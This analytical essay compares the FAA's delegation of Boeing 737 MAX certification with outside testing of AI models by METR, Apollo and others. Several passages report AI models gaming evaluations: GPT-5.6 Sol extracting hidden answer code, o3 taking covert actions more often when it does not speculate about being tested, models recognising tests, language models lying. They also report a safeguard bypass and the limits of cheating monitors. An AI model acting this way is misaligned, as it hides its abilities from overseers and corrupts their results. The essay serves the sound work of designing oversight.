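Boeing then found in flight tests that the MAX did not behave acceptably near a stall, when the wings begin to lose lift, and extended MCAS to low speeds to correct this. Revision C of the software requirements covered only high speeds, Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Boeing never updated its system safety assessment beyond Revision C, because it regarded high speed as the critical case. The reviewers found no documented safety analysis of the later versions.

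The low-speed version could also move the stabiliser much further, by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. Boeing assumed that a pilot would react correctly within four seconds if MCAS activated by mistake. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so the assumption gives

0.27 × 4 = about 1.1 degrees

before the pilot responds. But a pilot who takes a little over nine seconds faces the full 2.5 degrees. MCAS could then activate again. Boeing judged that repeated activations were no worse than one, on the assumption that the crew would correct the stabiliser each time.

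Another calculation concerned how often MCAS might fail. The rules tolerate a failure classed as "hazardous" only if its probability is no more than about one in ten million per flight hour. Boeing took credit for the fact that the aircraft would be in the relevant flight conditions only about one-thousandth of the time. MCAS itself therefore had to meet a much easier target:

10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴, or one failure in ten thousand hours

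The reviewers said this was not a standard industry method of meeting the rule. According to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020), Boeing's engineers let MCAS depend on a single sensor because the company's analysis did not rate the risk as catastrophic. That sensor measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both accident flights, a false reading set off MCAS repeatedly, and the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

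### Papers on different desks

The FAA's flight-test staff had learned of the low-speed change to MCAS, but key certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training told the inspector general that they had not, AIN reports. The MAX was certified as an amendment to an older design, so many of its certification documents were revisions of existing ones. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found the description of MCAS scattered across these documents.

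| What a reviewer needed to know | Where the information was | What the FAA had |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS also worked at low speed | Later software requirements and flight tests | Flight-test staff knew, but key certification engineers did not |
| How its parts fitted together | Several documents, many of them revisions of older papers | No single clear description |
| The assumptions behind the hazard ratings | Boeing's internal coordination sheets | A summary |
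| What would happen if several things failed together | An internal Boeing analysis | Nothing, because it did not require the analysis |
| What pilots would read about MCAS | Boeing's draft manual, until Boeing removed the information | The group that assessed training was not fully aware of MCAS |

European regulators had recommended that Boeing submit the analysis of combined failures as part of certification. The FAA could have asked for it too, although it might not have exposed the problem. Boeing had not updated the analysis after adding MCAS, because it already covered a worse case in which one sensor failed and the other gave a false reading. A reviewer would have had to notice that a single false reading could now be dangerous as well.

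The papers arrived late, which made them harder to use. AIN reports that Boeing gave the FAA its formal MCAS risk assessments in November 2016 and January 2017, more than four years into a five-year process. The FAA certified the aircraft on 8 March 2017, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), so it had at most ten weeks with the second set. FAA managers told the inspector general that such timing was not unusual. This is evidence against a special effort to hide MCAS, but it also suggests that the FAA routinely received safety papers too late to change a design.

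The FAA initially delegated about 40 per cent of the certification plans to Boeing and handed over more as the project went on. By 2016 the share had reached 87 per cent, including the flight-control and stabiliser plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The percentage is a poor measure of risk because it counts a plan for cabin fittings the same as one for flight controls. The choice of plans mattered more, and the FAA had at first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own engineers.

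The FAA relied on Boeing to tell it which changes were significant (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*). An out-of-date description could therefore make a system's review look safe to delegate. Once the FAA had delegated the review, its engineers had less reason to read later documents that might have corrected the description.

*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a 2021 report by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. The FAA still ended up with a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, and it did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments until after the first crash.

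An FAA engineer with every page about MCAS might well have accepted the system. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought a better-informed FAA would have changed the design. In its view, full knowledge of MCAS would probably have led the FAA to open an "issue paper", a formal record of a disputed or unusual point, because Boeing was using the stabiliser in a new way. But the reviewers knew which system to suspect, unlike the FAA's engineers in 2016, some of whom also had little experience. Boeing's four-second assumption also came from the FAA's own guidance for test flights, for which the reviewers could find no supporting study.

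### What unit members knew

The House Transportation Committee investigated the MAX for 18 months and reviewed about 600,000 pages of records, according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. Staff of the Democratic majority wrote its final report. The report blamed, among other things, a "culture of concealment" at Boeing and "conflicted representation", according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). "Conflicted representation" referred to the position of the unit members.

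The committee's most serious example was a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Several unit members knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. The later version of MCAS would have finished its full movement before that pilot reacted.

In 2015 a unit member asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor, the weakness behind both crashes. The question did not reach the FAA. In 2017, after deliveries had begun, Boeing discovered that a warning meant to show when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft. Boeing planned to fix it in a later software update. A unit member knew of the fault, but Boeing did not tell the FAA until after the first crash.

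Some of these cases have plausible explanations other than concealment. Engineers often see alarming results early in a project and expect the design to improve. One slow response in a simulator could look like an outlier, particularly when official guidance suggested a response time of four seconds. A unit member's job is to decide whether specific evidence meets specific rules, and they may not feel responsible for forwarding every worrying e-mail.

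Boeing's procedures also made informal contact difficult. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that unit members had to try to settle a problem within the ODA before involving the FAA's experts. They could contact the FAA directly about technical matters, but only to clarify one of its documented methods, and then had to give the ODA a summary of the conversation. An engineer with a vague worry about a sensor would have had no easy way to mention it to the FAA.

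In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot-training group about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them, Mark Forkner, of fraud in 2022. The admission concerned the FAA's decision on pilot training and does not explain why the FAA's own offices did not share other information about MCAS with each other.

The unit members also worked under pressure. A whistleblower gave the House committee a Boeing survey from November 2016, in which 39 per cent of the unit members who answered said they perceived undue pressure and 29 per cent said they worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey measured perceptions, and a person who feels pressure may still refuse to sign. Insurance Journal reported that the inspector general had also found evidence of undue pressure during those years, but that none of the issues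 related directly to the MAX. Pressure may help explain why unit members stayed silent about MCAS, but nobody has established this.

Boeing remained involved in the checking even while MCAS was being repaired. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that the company had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. They also concluded that FAA leaders may have obstructed the inspector general's review of the crashes. If so, the FAA limited its own overseer's access while it was struggling to get complete information from Boeing.

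### The law of 2020

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, made it unlawful for a supervisor at a manufacturer of large airliners to interfere with a unit member's work for the FAA, and allowed the FAA to fine the supervisor personally. Interference includes threats, harassment and other blatant behaviour intended to influence a finding, as well as giving a unit member other duties that conflict with the delegated work.

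This definition covers a manager who shouts at an engineer to sign a form, but it is harder to apply when an engineer receives a slightly smaller pay rise the following year. Unit members must report interference to a company office, which investigates and passes reports to the FAA. Employees who distrust the company's handling of complaints may also distrust this process.

Under current rules, neither the FAA nor the company may prohibit a unit member from communicating with FAA staff or seeking their advice. The FAA must also assign advisers to unit members who make findings of compliance, and must approve new members selected for that role. A unit member who asked in 2015 about a single sensor would today have a protected right to call the FAA and a named adviser there.

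Two other provisions address MCAS more closely. Manufacturers must disclose systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilot, and how those systems might fail. The FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has reviewed and validated the underlying assumptions about human behaviour. It would now have to examine the four-second assumption before delegating the finding to Boeing.

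The Act kept delegation and left unit members off the government's payroll, but it required a panel of experts to examine how well Boeing managed its ODA.

### What the expert panel could see

The panel met from March 2023 to February 2024, usually for at least two hours a week. Its members included specialists from NASA and the FAA. It reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and seven surveys conducted by Boeing and two unions. It also held over 250 interviews, each at least an hour long, with staff of Boeing and the FAA. The interviews took 11 weeks and covered six Boeing sites and every level from factory workers to a board member.

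Boeing controlled parts of this work in ways that resemble OpenAI's terms for its assessors. All requests went through two contacts at the company. The FAA panel signed confidentiality agreements that kept it from using assistants to search the documents and from publishing proprietary information. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, but the panel doesn't say whether the lawyers told them what to expect or what to avoid. The panel does not complain that Boeing refused requests, and it says it worked with the contacts to set up the process for obtaining documents.

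The panel also asked Boeing for measurements showing whether its efforts to protect unit members were working. Boeing supplied none, and the panel concluded that the company was not actively monitoring the results. Wider access might not have helped, because Boeing may never have collected the figures.

The panel made 27 findings and 53 recommendations. It credited Boeing with separating the administration of the ODA from its design engineers and business units in 2021 and, a year later, appointing an ombudsperson whom unit members could consult. These changes reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation.

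Boeing managers could still retaliate against employees who did checks for the FAA, through their salaries or the rankings that determine who loses work in a downturn. Some of these employees said that after someone raised a concern, their leaders' behaviour changed or they received new assignments they had not requested. Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. The supervisor who decided an engineer's pay also took part in the annual audit of that engineer's work for the FAA.

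The panel's interviews revealed distrust of Speak Up, Boeing's confidential reporting system, and employees preferred to take safety concerns to their managers. Managers who controlled pay and promotion could also have to investigate such reports, sometimes within their own part of the company. A concern could therefore reach a manager who was best placed to fix it but might also have the most to lose from recording it.

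Two problems came from the FAA. FAA employees described cases in which their managers made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the agency's oversight team and the unit members, without consulting either. FAA staff also asked unit members about matters outside their delegated work, such as suppliers and the safety of aircraft in service. Good relations made this easy, but the panel objected that it put unit members in the position of reporting on matters that were Boeing's or the FAA's responsibility. An engineer who becomes an informal source may find it harder to keep colleagues' trust.

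These findings rest mainly on interviews. The panel did not say what share of unit members feared retaliation, so it is impossible to tell how much had changed since 2016, when 29 per cent expressed such worries. According to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the agency accepted all 53 recommendations in September 2024: 44 for Boeing, seven for the agency and two for both.

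### The record that did not exist

On 5 January 2024, shortly before the panel finished its work, a door plug blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon. A door plug fills an opening for an optional exit. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the FAA, soon found evidence that the aircraft had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts that should have held the plug in place. Workers had opened the plug in September 2023 so that a supplier's staff could repair rivets.

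The investigators asked Boeing for the records of this work and the names of the employees who might have done it. On 6 March the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told a Senate committee that Boeing had still not named the 25 people on its door team, despite repeated requests. Boeing delivered the full list that day. It said it had given investigators some names early on, including those of door specialists, and that the request for the complete list was recent.

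How long Boeing took to produce the information therefore depends on which request the time is measured from. According to Homendy, the investigators had waited for much of the two months since the accident, whereas Boeing described its response as a quick answer to a new question.

Boeing told the Senate on 8 March that it had searched extensively for the work record its procedures required and believed nobody had created one. Homendy wrote five days later that the board still did not know who had opened and closed the plug. Investigators had also asked for security camera footage, but Boeing had told them that newer recordings had overwritten it. Homendy also worried that the attention to individual names would discourage factory workers from talking to investigators.

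The missing record slowed the investigation and removed both a safety check and the evidence of who had skipped it. If workers had created the record, it should have prompted an inspection when they closed the plug, and an inspector might have noticed the missing bolts. A safety authority at an AI lab would face a similar problem if engineers changed a monitoring system without logging the change. Even if its charter entitled it to read every log, it would find no record of the change.

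In June 2025 the board blamed the accident on Boeing's failure to give workers adequate training, guidance and oversight for recording the removal of parts. The FAA had been entitled to inspect the factory throughout, but the board found that the agency's audits and enforcement had been ineffective at getting Boeing to fix repeated problems with that process.

### Returning authority to Boeing

The Transportation Department's inspector general reached a similar view of the factory inspections. Between 2021 and 2023 the FAA carried out more than its minimum number of audits at Boeing's 737 and 787 factories and at suppliers, according to Anchorage Daily News' *FAA's failing system of monitoring Boeing blasted by federal watchdog* (2024). But *FAA Oversight of Boeing 737 and 787 Production* (2024) reports that the FAA did not use data to decide what to audit. The FAA also could not tell from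 its records system whether the same violation had happened before, so an inspector could treat a fault as new even if an earlier inspector had recorded it correctly.

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) also questioned the qualifications and independence of the people who performed inspections at Boeing. This concern extends beyond unit members to the company's quality inspectors and the FAA's review of them. If the first inspection is weak, an FAA audit of its paperwork may confirm only that someone completed the form.

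The inspector general added that the FAA had no established criteria for returning delegated authority to Boeing. The agency had taken over issuing final airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's ODA for three years from June. That September it let Boeing issue some certificates for both models again, alternating weeks with the FAA.

Alternating weeks is a sensible way to test a returned power, because the FAA can compare similar aircraft checked by its own inspectors and by Boeing's unit members. The agency said it had reviewed Boeing's production quality and that the change would free inspectors to watch earlier stages of assembly. That may be a better use of their time than checking finished aircraft, where panels can hide missing bolts. But without published criteria, outsiders could not judge whether Boeing had met a standard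 or the FAA had simply become more confident.

The FAA agreed to all 14 of the inspector general's 2021 recommendations and planned to complete them by the end of 2025, but two were still open in June 2026. One concerned the rule for certifying changes to older aircraft designs. The other was for the FAA to document approvals and procedures in the group that assesses pilot training, which had not fully known about MCAS.

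### What the FAA lacked and what it failed to use

A few of the failures came from missing rights. Boeing could change many operating procedures in its pilots' manual without FAA approval, because FAA guidance allowed it to leave them out of the official flight manual. Before the 2020 law, unit members had no clear statutory protection for informal contact with the agency. Investigators of the door plug could not obtain one record, despite their powers, because nobody had made it.

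Most of what went wrong with MCAS, however, involved rights the FAA already had. It could have kept the safety documents it later delegated, asked for the analysis the Europeans wanted, or refused to certify the aircraft until it had an up-to-date assessment. Its flight-test staff already knew about the low-speed change. The agency had too few experienced engineers, and more access would have given them even more to read. Apparently nobody had the job of following MCAS from one document to the next.

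The Joint Authorities Technical Review suggested that the FAA refuse a description of a function when a company has split that description among several documents. A safety authority at a lab could adopt the same rule by requiring one current description of each safeguard, with a list of changes since the last review. The lab's staff would combine the pieces, and the authority could check the result against selected original documents. A lab could still write a misleading description, but one person would be responsible for providing a complete one.

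Delegation itself is harder to copy. A unit member checks an aircraft against rules that regulators have developed over decades, including a numerical limit for hazardous failures. That limit let outside reviewers see that Boeing had taken unusual credit for flight conditions and explain why it mattered. AI developers and their overseers have no comparable agreed limit on how often a model may try to escape its test environment. A lab employee who made findings for a safety authority would therefore have to decide both what counts as safe and whether the model meets that standard. If the employee also relied on the lab's own testing software, the authority would have little independent basis for disagreeing.

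The FAA also has legal power over the product. Boeing cannot deliver an airliner to an American airline without a certificate, and the FAA grounded the MAX after the second crash. The assessors at OpenAI, by contrast, work under agreements with the company and cannot stop a training run. A joint lab's founding governments could give its safety authority the power to stop one, but they would still have to decide what evidence the lab must provide before a run may start.

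## Testing an AI model with the lab's own tools

When the FAA doubts a manufacturer's figures, its own pilots can fly the aircraft. Outside testers of an AI model usually have to run it on the lab's servers, so they rely on the lab for part of the test even when they choose the tasks and write the report.

### Seven layers between a task and a score

A score depends on more than the checkpoint that answers the tester's tasks. A change in any of the layers below can raise or lower it.

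| Layer | What can change without the tester noticing | A check that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint served | An older, faulty or different version answers the tasks | Someone with access to the servers records the model file's fingerprint during the test and again at release |
| Interface | Hidden instructions, default settings or missing options alter the replies | The tester repeats some tasks on a direct connection to the model and compares the replies |
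| Safeguards | A filter blocks or weakens replies, so the model looks less able | The tester runs the same tasks with safeguards on and off |
| Evaluation harness | Its tools, memory or retries help or hinder the model | The tester runs the tasks in a second harness and reads the code of both |
| Compute and rate limits | Runs stop early, or the model gets less time to work | The tester repeats tasks with larger budgets and counts unfinished runs |
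| Logs | The lab supplies a summary or part of the record instead of all of it | The tester matches the logs against its own record of requests |
| Scorer | The model gets credit for a shortcut, or loses it on a broken task | People rescore a sample without seeing the first score |

The fingerprint in the first row is a short code calculated from the model file. If anyone alters the file, even slightly, the code changes.

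Many of these changes can happen by accident. In November 2025 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max over about two weeks. On 11 November OpenAI told METR which checkpoint was final. A day later it warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and said METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR collected new results and sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November. If OpenAI had overlooked the bug, METR might have published scores for a faulty model.

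The interface caused METR smaller problems. It had no option for requesting several replies at once, so METR's harness used more tokens per action. METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget until then, and found that anything above 5 million helped only modestly. The connection that displayed the model's reasoning also lacked "zero data retention", under which a company doesn't store what its customers send. If a lab stores a tester's private tasks and they end up in its training data, the next model may score well because it was trained on them.

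Safeguards can make a capable model look harmless. OpenAI wrote in its system card for GPT-5.6 that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. A tester who leaves the safeguards on learns what an ordinary customer could do with the model, but needs them off to learn what someone who stole it could do.

Token budgets can have a large effect too. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget in a test of hacking skills from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and performance improved by up to 59 per cent. Performance was still rising at the highest budget. A lab that capped testers at 10 million tokens to protect busy servers would make its model look weaker than it is.

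The scorer matters most when a model cheats. METR often expresses a model's ability as a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to OpenAI, METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about six after people reviewed the runs and disqualified those in which the model had exploited a shortcut.

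### What METR could check about GPT-5.6 Sol

When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it access to the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer safeguards. Both ran on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI also let METR read the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. It provided updated answers to METR's questionnaire about risks and a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's own harness for coding agents.

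METR ran its own tasks in its own harness, so it could see what the model did and decide how to score it. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in this way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, which would have counted as a success if METR had scored only the final answer.

The result depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding the attempts gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. METR considered none of these figures robust.

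METR still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond other leading models and couldn't fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it, so it relied more on the company's figures than it would have if its own measurement had worked.

METR also had to trust OpenAI about things it could not check through a connection to OpenAI's servers, such as whether the tested checkpoint was the one OpenAI would release and whether the chain of thought was complete. METR praised OpenAI for not training the model against its chain of thought, which could have taught the model to hide its intentions, and for extensively monitoring the model's internal use. METR could read the incidents OpenAI had reported, but could not look for any that the monitoring had missed.

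METR published a summary of the assurances OpenAI gave it for the evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI stated that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, that training had not directly pressed the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it knew of no evidence contradicting METR's main results. It also stated that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR wrote that it had not independently verified these statements and had assumed they were true.

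An attestation of this kind still has some value because it makes a company consider specific questions and leaves a record that others can hold against it if an answer proves false. But the company may be sincerely mistaken, as OpenAI presumably was on 11 November, when it named a final checkpoint without mentioning the bug.

OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's text about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and it didn't change its conclusions or tone because of the review. METR was free to publish anything that depended only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". It also called the work an excellent step forward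 and was glad to try out the methods without the friction of a formal oversight relationship.

### What each level of access removes

In *Expanding External Access* (January 2026), Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for outside evaluators. Each level combines access to the model, information about it, and time. The table lists the main additions at each level and, in the last column, what they imply for a tester's dependence on the lab.

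| Level | What the tester can do | What the lab discloses | What the tester no longer has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query several checkpoints, read the chain of thought, switch filters on and off | Hidden instructions, list of safeguards, statements about internal tests | How far a reply reflects the model or its filters |
| AL2 | Train the model further on chosen data, control how it selects words, see the probability of each word | Detailed methods of internal tests, settings used in operation | The lab's choice of settings, and its own attempts to draw out hidden abilities |
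| AL3 | Inspect and change the model's internal activity, test the filters separately | Full internal reports and transcripts, harness design, detailed contents of the training data | The lab's summaries of its own results |

The first two levels allow at least 20 business days, and the third allows more. The access METR listed for GPT-5.6 Sol is closest to AL1, because it included the chain of thought but not further training, word probabilities or internal activity.

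Charnock and colleagues think developers could already offer AL2 without serious risk to security. They link the three levels to phrases in the European Union's code of practice, from "best practice" to "more innovative", but acknowledge that others may read the code differently. More access also exposes more secrets, since a tester who sees word probabilities, for example, may be able to work out the model's size. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tested a closed model with full internal access, so the case for AL3 relied on tests of models whose files are public.

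Labs' experiments give some idea of what outsiders miss without access to a model's reasoning and internal activity. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that when Apollo and OpenAI removed speculation about being tested from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3, the model's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such speculation, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. Anthropic examined the internal activity of its model Mythos Preview and found signs that it suspected a test in 6.5 per cent of cases, although the model had said so in only 0.8 per cent.

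Apollo's business is evaluation, so it would benefit from wider access. But these results show that the model's replies alone can understate how it behaves when it does not suspect a test. Apollo proposes that outside evaluators get access equivalent to what a lab's own evaluators used, unless the lab can show that the outsiders don't need it. Outsiders would then need to know what the lab's evaluators had used, and they would again depend on the lab for that information.

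None of the three levels guarantees that the model being tested is the one the lab will release. Even at AL3, the lab can keep the model on its own servers and provide access through an interface, so a tester needs a way to check that the data it receives is genuine.

### Did the developer return the real answer?

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested how well an auditor could detect a substituted answer and asked whether extra queries or computing power could make up for limited access. Charnock and colleagues had doubted that one kind of access could replace another.

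For each experiment, Goyal and colleagues used a small neural network, called a probe, as the auditor. They trained it on examples with known answers and tested it on new ones. They varied how much of the model's inner workings the probe could access, how many queries it received, and how many adjustable numbers the probe had (their measure of compute). They ran every combination 64 times.

| Task | Models under audit | Queries | Measure of success |
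|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | Average error |
| Detect an answer that belongs to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | AUROC |
| Detect a lie by a language model | Four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | AUROC |

A classifier sorts inputs into categories, such as loan applicants into "accept" and "reject". AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen bad answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

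The first task concerns fairness. The probe had to estimate

gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|

If a model accepts 60 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of the other, the gap is 0.15. More queries cut the average error in estimating this gap by 0.04 to 0.10 in probes of moderate size or larger. A larger probe cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Seeing inside the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small effect makes sense because the gap is a difference between averages of the model's outputs, which the auditor already has.

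The second task comes closest to the problem of a lab's interface. Suppose an auditor asks a bank's model about one loan applicant, and the bank returns the model's real decision on somebody else. In the experiment, half of the answers were substitutes of this kind. Goyal and colleagues chose substitutes that reversed the model's decision but were hard to tell from honest answers.

When the probe had access only to the accept-or-reject decision, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries. A rejection looks the same whichever applicant it belongs to, so the probe could have detected the substitution only by learning to predict the model's own decisions.

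Auditors did better when they could see more of the model. Small neural networks like these process an input in several layers and then produce a raw score, which they turn into a decision. Averaged over all the query and probe sizes, access to the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08, and access to the layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05. Goyal and colleagues suggest that this first layer may keep traces of the input that later layers have lost, which an auditor can compare with the question it asked.

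Together these gains bring the average to about 0.69, which is much better than guessing but too low for an auditor to accuse a developer based on one answer. The average includes probes trained with a single query per model. More queries helped, especially when the probe had access to the model's internals, but the benefit levelled off at around 100 queries.

An auditor who sees only the model's decisions could therefore send thousands of extra queries and be no closer to detecting the substitution. This supports Charnock and colleagues' view that more of one resource does not always make up for a lack of another. In the experiment, the internal data truthfully showed how the model had processed the substitute, but in a real audit the developer would supply that data too. Goyal and colleagues expect several consistent layers to be harder to fake than a single decision, but they did not test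 whether an auditor could catch a developer who tried.

### Lies, and the limits of the experiments

For the third task, the researchers used existing transcripts of language models answering simple true-or-false questions, some of them under instructions to deceive. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts but no view inside the model. It reached 0.92 with 100 transcripts and a view of one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and that view. The first visible layer added 0.13 on average, but each further layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times as large added at most 0.035 when it had 3,000 transcripts.

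The scores behind the averages varied between models. The probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model when it had only the text of the replies. Full access raised the score by 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral. A rule that gives auditors just enough access to check one model might not give them enough to check another.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one test, a model lied by changing the answer it had given in neutral conditions when it was under pressure to help with something harmful. The probes for two of the models did no better than chance on these lies. More training data often made the results on unfamiliar lies slightly worse, perhaps because the probes learned details peculiar to the lies they were trained on. A safety authority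 that bought such a detector could find that it did very well on practice examples but missed the lies the authority was looking for.

Goyal and colleagues do not claim that their curves represent every audit. In the first two tasks, each classifier had five inputs and fewer than 900 adjustable numbers, compared with tens of billions in the language models. A finding about which of three layers helps most may not carry over to a model with eighty layers. The researchers also generated the classifiers' training data artificially. In the third task, the models were realistic in size, but the lies were mostly about simple facts and came from a prepared collection.

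To train their probes, the researchers also needed to know the right answers. A real auditor rarely has hundreds of models for which somebody has already labelled every substituted answer. But a better method might detect more with the same access. The experiments are good reason to ask what a particular test needs, but they don't establish how many layers or queries a safety authority should demand from its lab.

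### Banks' risk models and Volkswagen's diesel cars

Banking regulators have also let banks measure their own risks. A bank must fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, or capital, so that it can absorb losses, and riskier loans require more capital. From 2007, German banks could use their own models to estimate how likely borrowers were to default, if their regulator approved. A lower estimate reduced the capital a bank needed.

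Behn, Haselmann and Vig examined the effects in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, a study of individual German loans. Banks moved their loans to the new rules in stages, so the economists could compare loans under the old and new rules in the same years. They found that actual default rates exceeded the models' estimates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. If a model had predicted 20 defaults among a thousand borrowers, 25 to 30 would have defaulted.

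These years included the financial crisis, when even models built in good faith on data from calmer times could have underestimated risk. The comparison reduces this problem because loans under both systems faced the same recession, although banks did not move their loans in random order. The interest rates are harder to explain as an honest mistake, because banks charged more for loans made under the new system. This suggests that they knew these loans were riskier than they reported to regulators.

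The interest rate was useful evidence because the bank had set it for its own purposes. An AI lab also makes judgements for its own use, such as which staff may use a new model or what its agents may do without permission. If a lab tells its safety authority that a model is harmless but forbids its own engineers to leave it running overnight, the authority has reason to ask why.

Regulators had approved the banks' models, but how far off the estimates were became clear only after actual defaults. A safety authority would want to check a lab's estimates before an accident happens.

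The Volkswagen emissions case shows what outsiders can achieve by changing the conditions of a test. American regulators relied largely on measurements that carmakers took themselves in a laboratory, by running a car on rollers through a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen fitted its diesel cars with software that recognised the test and fully applied the pollution controls only during it. The company later said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

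In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, drove three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and a Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW stayed mostly within the limit, which made faulty equipment an unlikely explanation. Both Volkswagens had passed the official test when the researchers ran it in a California state laboratory, so an independent tester who only repeated that procedure would have confirmed the company's results.

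The road tests proved that something was wrong but did not reveal the software. Volkswagen at first offered technical explanations and recalled cars for a supposed repair. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after California's regulator found that the repaired cars still polluted too much and American officials threatened not to certify the next year's models.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to recognise emissions tests, but an AI model may learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it. In both cases, testers need results from conditions that resemble real use. For AI models, these are easiest to get when the developer publishes the model file and anyone can run it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen models from June 2025 with "No company involvement". After a closed model's release, testers can use it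 as ordinary customers. Before release, the closest thing to real use is the work that the lab's own staff do with the model, and the lab controls the records of that work.

### Borrowed tools that a tester can check

Outside testers still have good reasons to use a lab's tools despite these problems. The lab has often spent months learning how to get the best performance from its model, and an outsider with a poor harness may underestimate a dangerous ability. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking tasks when the harness regularly condensed the record of earlier steps so that the model could keep track of them. A tester without that feature would have seen weaker results. OpenAI therefore asks outside evaluators of its models' abilities to run at least one baseline test in Codex, which it calls a "common floor".

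Rebuilding such tools also takes money, computing power and days from testing windows that are often short. Even METR could not exactly compare OpenAI's Codex with its own harness for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, because the two could not run on the same set of tasks. In the comparison METR did manage, the model did worse with Codex, with an estimated time horizon of under an hour, compared with about 2 hours and 40 minutes with METR's harness. METR suspected that OpenAI had designed Codex for a different kind of work.

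A lab's harness can therefore draw out more or less of a model's ability than another harness, depending on the task. To find the most a model can do, testers should try both if they have time and report the higher result once they have ruled out cheating. Comparing models from different companies requires using the same harness for each, even if it suits some better than others.

Outside evaluators can use a lab's tool and still check its results themselves. The UK AI Security Institute used OpenAI's Codex to help build a stronger test of GPT-5.5's safeguards, and its experts found a way round them that worked on all the harmful cyber requests OpenAI had provided. METR used a monitor running on OpenAI's GPT-5 to look for cheating by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and METR staff judged 14 of those 27 to be real cases of cheating.

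METR also tested the monitor on runs by other models in which it already knew that cheating had occurred, and the monitor caught 95 per cent of them. This did not prove that the monitor would recognise every new way of cheating, but METR had measured its reliability without having to ask OpenAI. METR had no comparable test for OpenAI's statement that training had not pressured the model to hide its reasoning.

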